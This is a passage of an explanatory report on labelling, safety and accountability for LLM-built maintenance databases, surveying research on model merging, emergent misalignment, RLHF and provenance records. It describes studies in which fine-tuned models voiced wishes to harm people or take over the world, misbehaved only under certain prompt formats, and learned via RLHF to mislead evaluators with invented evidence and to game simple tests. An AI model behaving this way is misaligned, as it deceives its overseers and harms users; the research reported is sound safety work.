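One remedy combines a specialised model with a general one that has had safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces MergeAlign, which needs no further training. It takes a base model's parameters θ and two models made from that base, a domain expert θ_d and a safety-trained model θ_a, and adds both sets of changes to the base:

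merged model = θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ)

If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in the expert and 0.47 in the safety-trained model, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.03, or 0.55.

The researchers merged 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models that specialised in medicine and finance. On 3,680 safety prompts, the merged models were about as safe as the general model, and they lost little performance on specialist tests. Averaging all the parameters instead of adding the changes lowered safety scores by about 10%. Ordinary safety training of the specialist models, again with a small set of added parameters, made the medical model about 15% safer but did not make the finance model safer, and it reduced the specialist performance of both.

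The merger also worked for a programming model, but it made a mathematics model both less safe and worse at mathematics. The safety prompts were general, so the results provide little evidence about whether the merged medical model would recommend a dangerous dose. All the models were small and are now old.

### Emergent misalignment

Wrong training examples can teach a model wrong facts and also make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

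In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested fine-tuning on advice in eight fields, including health, law, science and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions for each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

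Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Bad advice is typical of such characters, so training on it makes their other behaviour more likely. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that is associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

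The experiments also varied the share of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. The internal pattern was already more active at 5%, when the behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

Many of the gold standards discussed earlier contain errors in more than a third of their items, but these error rates are only loosely comparable with the thresholds here. A model was instructed to write the bad advice, so its errors were consistently harmful, whereas experts' errors are scattered and rarely dangerous in themselves. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, similarly separates competent, intentional bad behaviour from isolated errors and random noise in its ratings.

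Fine-tuning on human-written answers can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The top-voted answers caused some misalignment, and the most down-voted ones caused more. Part of this effect may be the general loss of safety training that Cao and colleagues measured. Website votes are also weaker evidence of correctness than expert review.

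### How often it happens

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of bad content from that of fine-tuning itself. They reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one run.

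Bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models tested. This is partly because the test questions were about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of reckless medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Stopping training early sometimes helps. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task, but they could never do this with medical advice. Putting the examples in the prompt instead of training on them does not fully prevent misalignment either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which bad medical and security examples in a prompt made 2–17% of answers misaligned.

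### Correcting the wrong answers

Training on correct examples can reverse much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used the same amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code.

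Someone who finds wrong answers in a training set can also delete or correct them before training. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two options on a training set of 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many harmless chats. Epifano chose some of the bad answers at random and either removed them or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions.

| Change before training | Misaligned answers |
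|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| A quarter of the bad answers deleted | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 14.1% |

Correcting bad answers also worked better than deleting them when the test was repeated with a second model and with financial advice. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them showed no clear benefit, so new wording alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. When Epifano trained already misaligned models on 1,712 corrected answers, their misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions worked equally well, reducing the rate to 2.5%, while training on the same number of ordinary chats reduced it to 14.9%.

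These experiments support careful labelling, because correct answers in a narrow field improved the model's behaviour well beyond that field. They give less support to expert labelling, since GPT-4o wrote the correct examples for Wang and colleagues, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive commercial model, wrote Epifano's. Experts may still be necessary where no model or layperson can tell that an answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers, which only a specialist is likely to catch, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

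### Whether the repair lasts

The speed of the reversal is in doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to repair it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared. Length is less likely to explain Epifano's result, because the corrected answers were about as long as the originals and the comparison chats were of similar length. However, that repair took many more examples.

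A model retrained to correct misbehaviour may still misbehave in particular settings. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they gave misaligned answers again when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string.

Mixing good and bad data had a similar effect. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. GPT-4o trained on it gave no misaligned replies to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

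A general safety test could miss misbehaviour that appears only when the input looks like a work order. This matters for technical work because nearly every request to a specialised model resembles its training data. A plant that has found and corrected bad labels should therefore test the model with prompts in the format it will receive.

### Training on approval

Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to earn higher ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this method makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

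One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. After the model was trained on a general measure of human preference, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

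A second model wrote programs, and students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to check them. The researchers had too few human ratings to train the model on. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, since the students also tended to rely on a few simple tests. After training, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and the students approved wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

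Both models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. A specialist with an hour and the right documents would presumably be harder to mislead, but reviewers of large databases also work quickly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported a similar problem. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%. In simulated sales conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

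Researchers have since looked for better training signals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate makes them less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring. The feedback came from AI, so the result does not show that debate would protect a human reviewer.

A plant could create the same problem by training its extractor on reviewers' clicks. If reviewers accept "bearing wear" because it sounds plausible, the model will learn to supply plausible causes that the notes do not mention. Training on labels that engineers write from the original note, or after inspecting the part, does not reward answers for sounding convincing. Engineers could also inspect the parts behind a random sample of accepted statements. If the share of statements that reviewers accept rises but the share confirmed by inspection does not, the model is probably learning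 to produce what reviewers find convincing.

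## Who can answer for a generated statement

The sixth premise is that with labels, someone can answer for each statement. Suppose the rice mill's database lists "bearing wear" for the dryer elevator, so the mill orders spare bearings. A few months later the new bearing seizes for lack of grease, as the old one had. The plant manager wants to know who decided that the old bearing had worn out.

### What accountability requires

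In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the mill, the actor might be an engineer who approved the triple, and the forum the plant manager.

Bovens wrote about European institutions, but the definition also suits a database. The consequences need not be punishments, since a forum can also praise the actor, block a decision or damage a reputation. But if an engineer can ignore the manager's question without consequences, any answer is only voluntary information.

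Accountability is different from transparency, traceability and liability, though it is easy to confuse with them. Transparency lets people look at the database but doesn't oblige anyone to answer their questions. Traceability links the triple to the note it came from, so the manager can see the words "brg chng" but not who interpreted them as wear. Legal liability determines who has to pay for harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse liability with responsibility. The mill's owner could be liable for a fire without being able to explain any of the triples.

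In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies her argument to machine learning and combines it with Bovens's definition. In Nissenbaum's account, people deserve blame for harm that their faulty actions caused, and are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. In Bovens's terms, blame therefore helps to identify the actor, and harm helps to identify the forum. At the mill, the forum should include the technicians who work beside the elevator. A company can also make someone accountable who is not at fault, because of their position or their ability to explain.

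Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. Many people contribute to a system, developers treat "bugs" as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can dismiss any misdiagnosis as one of the expected errors.

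A plant could misuse an error bound in the same way. Engineers who have shown that fewer than 1% of triples are wrong might treat the "bearing wear" error as part of that 1%, even if someone could easily have prevented it. Better evidence for premise 4 can therefore weaken accountability unless the plant still investigates individual errors.

### One wrong triple, three causes

The answer to the manager's question depends on how the error arose. The training labels may have been wrong, the model may have erred despite correct labels, or an expert may have approved the error.

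Suppose first that an engineer labelled a dozen notes about changed bearings as "bearing wear", and the model learned to do the same. If the plant kept names with its labels, the manager can find the engineer, who can explain those labels. Perhaps the engineer chose them because the plant's list of codes had no entry for an unknown cause. But the engineer never saw the note about the dryer elevator and can't explain why the model treated it like the others. Different labels might have prevented the error, but so might a better list of codes, a better choice of training texts or a stricter test.

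Now suppose the labels were right. Wherever a note gave no cause, the engineer recorded "cause unknown", but the model still wrote "bearing wear", perhaps because worn bearings are common in its original training text. The manager can find the engineer, but the engineer made no mistake. Nobody can give a reason for the triple, because nobody decided on it. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet, which plays a part in a shooting but has no intentions.

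The people who chose the model and let its output into the database without review could have prevented this error. They can answer for that decision, though not for the reasoning behind the triple. Test labels are useful as evidence about the decision. If the tests showed that the model often invented causes, the manager can ask why the plant used it anyway.

If an expert approved the error, that reviewer is the clearest person for the manager to question. The reviewer saw this triple, could have rejected it, and should be able to explain why they accepted it or admit that they had no reason. The reviewer's actual power depended on the review screen and the workload. A reviewer who could not see the note, or who had no way to record an unknown cause, had little chance of judging the triple correctly.

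Real errors often have more than one of these causes, so several people share responsibility. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any of its members, or each person in proportion to their part. Individual accountability, the last of these, is the fairest but needs the most information. A customer who buys the mill's data could instead hold the company to account and leave it to find out what went wrong. That works even when the model erred by itself, but it depends on the company accepting responsibility for the output, not on who wrote the labels.

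### Tracing a statement to a training label

A model does not keep its training labels as retrievable records. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research up to March 2025, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. Each label slightly changes many parameters, which other labels also change.

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each example contributed to an output. One simple approach looks at a single training step. The gradient of a loss is a list showing how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. In the simplest kind of training, a step on one label changes the loss on a later statement by approximately:

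change in loss ≈ −step size × (gradient for the label · gradient for the statement)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradients are (2, −1) for the label and (3, 1) for "bearing wear", and the step size is 0.01. The dot product of the gradients is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Multiplied by the step size, this gives a 0.05 fall in the loss on "bearing wear", which raises the probability of "bearing wear" by about 5%, for example from 0.200 to 0.210. Adding up these changes over all of training gives each label a score for its influence.

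A high score does not show that a label was wrong, since the label with the most influence on the dryer elevator's triple might correctly describe a worn-out bearing. The scores are also approximate, and an output may depend on hundreds of small influences. In the casting project, each of the 173 training texts would have had a positive or negative score for every triple the model wrote.

A more direct test is to leave out the suspect labels, train the model again and see whether the error disappears. A plant with a few hundred labels could realistically do this, even with a commercial model whose parameters are secret, as long as the supplier offers fine-tuning. But if a dozen labels produce the same error, removing one may change nothing, because the other eleven remain. The plant would already have to suspect all twelve to remove them together. Training also involves some randomness, so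 the plant would need several runs to be sure that the labels made the difference.

None of this helps much with the model's original training. Hohensinner and colleagues say that researchers can trace knowledge from the parameters to its source only if developers disclose both, and the major developers keep their training data secret. If "bearing wear" came from web text in that data, the plant may be able to show that its own labels were not to blame, but it probably can't identify the text responsible.

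Worked examples in a prompt are easier to investigate. The plant can store the whole prompt with each output, then remove an example and run the request again to see whether the output changes. But the person who wrote the example can explain only the example, not the model's output.

### Experts in a chatbot project

The link between experts and their work can also break before training starts. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) describe a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers worked within the team for 12 weeks in 2025.

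The developers wanted recordings of real consultations between lecturers and the university's teaching experts, but recording could have undermined the lecturers' trust. Instead, 18 experts typed advice to a simulated lecturer, producing just over 130 dialogues. The developers considered these too few for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the experts' work. They had no time to check these directly, so they looked only at what the model produced after training on them.

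Experts also lost much of their role in testing. They helped revise the scoring criteria in three workshops, but found it tedious to rate whole conversations. The developers took over the rating because they thought they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. The developers also used a model judge and adjusted its prompts until its rankings came closer to the human ones.

If this chatbot gave a lecturer bad advice, the experts could each explain the dialogues they had written, but not the 1,000 imitations of those dialogues. The developers could explain how they built the system, but by their own account they were not experts in teaching. A university could truthfully advertise that experts had contributed to the training data and the tests, but no expert could answer for a particular piece of advice.

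The experts worried more about losing control of their knowledge. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it might take over the job. Some also struggled to understand how the model judge would use their criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance how a project will use their contributions, agreeing on limits with them, and letting them review synthetic examples. The study covers one small team and did not follow up any harmful answer, so it shows how experts can lose touch with a system's output but not how often that happens.

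### Keeping the approval with the statement

Output review avoids the problem of tracing influence because the approval can stay attached to the statement, as it does in Raj's system and SSKG Hub. This is part of its provenance, a record of where the statement came from and who changed or approved it. A full record for the dryer elevator might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
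| Source | The work order's number and the words "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng" |
| Model's proposal | "Bearing wear", with the model's version, the prompt and the date |
| Reviewer | Name, job and date of the decision |
| Evidence the reviewer saw | The note only, with no inspection report |
| Decision | Changed to "bearing changed, cause unknown" |
| Reason | The note does not mention wear |

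The last three entries let the manager question the decision properly. With only a name and a time, the manager would have to ask the reviewer to remember one triple among thousands. The record should also keep the model's proposal after a correction, so that an investigator can tell the model's mistakes from the reviewer's. It is best to plan these fields early to avoid the kind of delay that a missing field caused at the National Vulnerability Database.

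Training and test labels need different documentation, because they do not correspond one-to-one with the statements a model produces. A datasheet can describe the whole collection, including the labellers' qualifications, the guidelines they followed, how they settled disagreements and which categories they found difficult. If the engineer labelled a dozen replaced bearings as worn because the list of codes had no "cause unknown" option, a good datasheet would show this. The manager would then know to question whoever wrote the list.

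Cooper and colleagues count documentation such as datasheets among an industry's standards of care, which give people a baseline for judging whether someone worked properly. They warn that documentation does not guarantee accountability. That still requires someone to read the datasheet and have the right to demand an explanation.

### What the law requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets rules on data, records and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 10, developers must manage their data preparation, including annotation and labelling. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not require experts to write the labels, or developers to record the name of the person who wrote each one.

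Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and overriding their output. Neither article generally requires a named person to approve each output.

The Act comes closest to premise 6 in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, and the log must identify them. Some uses by police and border authorities are exempt.

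These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. The new date for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The date for high-risk systems built into products is 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

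Many maintenance databases will probably fall outside these rules. Under the European Union's amendment, software is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or quality control that have no bearing on safety. A database that only helps a mill order spares is therefore unlikely to count, but one that determines when somebody inspects an overheating bearing might.

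Even then, the Act may not apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment left AI in machinery mainly to the law on machinery. The European Commission can add matching requirements under that law. For now, a mill that wants named approvals will mostly have to introduce them itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on software that finds abnormalities in medical images covers cases where clinicians' readings serve as the reference standard. The agency recommends that manufacturers report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications and experience, what instructions and patient information they had, and how the manufacturer combined conflicting readings. It also recommends that clinicians who set the reference not take part in the study that measures the software's performance. Under this guidance, which is not binding, the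 manufacturer answers for how it tested the software rather than for each result.

### Blame without control

Attaching a name to every statement can also be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame someone who had only limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

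The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the Therac-25 shows why the nearest person is often the wrong one to blame. In the 1980s, this radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. One operator had become used to its cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety, and did not notice that the machine was about to give an overdose. But the accidents also resulted from software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate investigation of earlier reports.

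According to the encyclopedia, most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person had some control over the outcome, could foresee the consequences and was free to act differently. A reviewer checking 1,000 triples in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. That may be enough time to compare a triple with a short note, but not to look up the machine's history or ask the technician. If "bearing wear" wrongly passes review, the manager who set the quota should have to explain it too.

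A plant can reduce the unfairness by giving reviewers the source, enough time, the option to mark a cause as unknown and the authority to stop a bad batch. The Artificial Intelligence Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Reviewers without this support can still describe what they did, but it would be unfair to blame them.

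Reviewers can also get little credit for doing much of the work. AIhub extends Elish's idea to the constant corrections that prevent most failures and make the AI system look more reliable than it is. A provenance record that keeps the model's original proposals can protect reviewers by showing how many errors they caught, though it can also expose their mistakes.

### Anonymous labellers and careless approvals

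Some labels come from contract workers whom the developer knows only by a number. Accountability is still possible, because the labelling firm can keep their names and answer for their work as an organisation. For high-risk systems, the amended Act requires developers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the developer needs to comply. A labelling firm could plausibly count as a supplier.

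A labelling firm may be able to explain its procedures without knowing why a worker chose a particular label. A plant can likewise lose the reasons for a decision when an engineer retires. Bovens writes that the conduct of organisations is often a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". For a difficult label, a written reason may therefore be more useful than the name of the person who chose it.

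Approvals can be worthless even when the record is complete, because a log can show that someone clicked "accept" but not that they read the note. Very short review times are a warning sign, though a reviewer can leave a triple on the screen without looking at it. A better check is to add a few wrong triples to the queue and remove them afterwards. The experts who reviewed ratings of teaching caught 44% of planted errors. At that rate, a reviewer would miss all of six planted errors only about 3% of the time (0.56⁶), so someone who misses all six probably isn't checking carefully, unless the errors were unusually hard to spot.

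The consequences of a mistake also affect how people review. Bovens notes that officials often adjust their behaviour because they expect a forum to judge them. An engineer who expects questions may check more carefully, but one who fears punishment for every wrong approval may reject correct triples to be safe. The trial of SSKG Hub by He and colleagues did not compare named with anonymous reviewers, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

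### Human authorship in the ontology

Experts could write the rules that every statement has to follow, instead of labelling examples or approving each statement. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proposes a system like this for work such as checking healthcare bills. An expert writes an ontology of the field, and a language model then turns it into code, including invariants, which are rules that must always hold.

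When the system runs, separate AI agents can only propose changes. A central program, the "meta-agent", checks each proposal against all the invariants before accepting it. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone would fit the budget, but together they would exceed it by $5,000. The meta-agent receives both proposals, so it can refuse one.

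The program records every decision in a ledger that nobody can erase or rewrite, and gives the broken rule as the reason for each refusal. Sterling proves that the design preserves the invariants and records the decisions whatever the language models propose. The proof applies to the design, and Sterling acknowledges that real software has bugs.

An engineer at the rice mill could write one rule for every work order: it may state a cause of failure only if it cites an inspection. The system would then reject an uncited "bearing wear" for the dryer elevator, whatever the model had learned from its training labels. If someone questioned the rejection, the engineer could explain the rule and change it, which is much easier than explaining how a label affected a model's parameters.

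The engineer would answer for the rule, though, not for each statement that satisfies it. Sterling's guarantee does not cover rules that fail to express the real policy, because the system enforces whatever rule it is given. The inspection rule also can't show whether an inspector was right. If a model has to decide whether the order cites an inspection, it could get that wrong too.

Humans also write only part of the system in this design. Sterling argues that experts are most needed to write and refine the ontology, and leaves a language model to turn it into code. The model can make mistakes in that step, as happened at Siemens, where every rule that an older model translated needed correction. Somebody who understands what the expert intended therefore has to review the code before the plant relies on it.

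This is still far less work than reviewing every triple, and it leaves people fewer decisions to explain. Under the inspection rule, the database would leave the dryer elevator's cause blank until a technician who had examined the old bearing recorded what was wrong with it, and that technician could then answer the manager's question.
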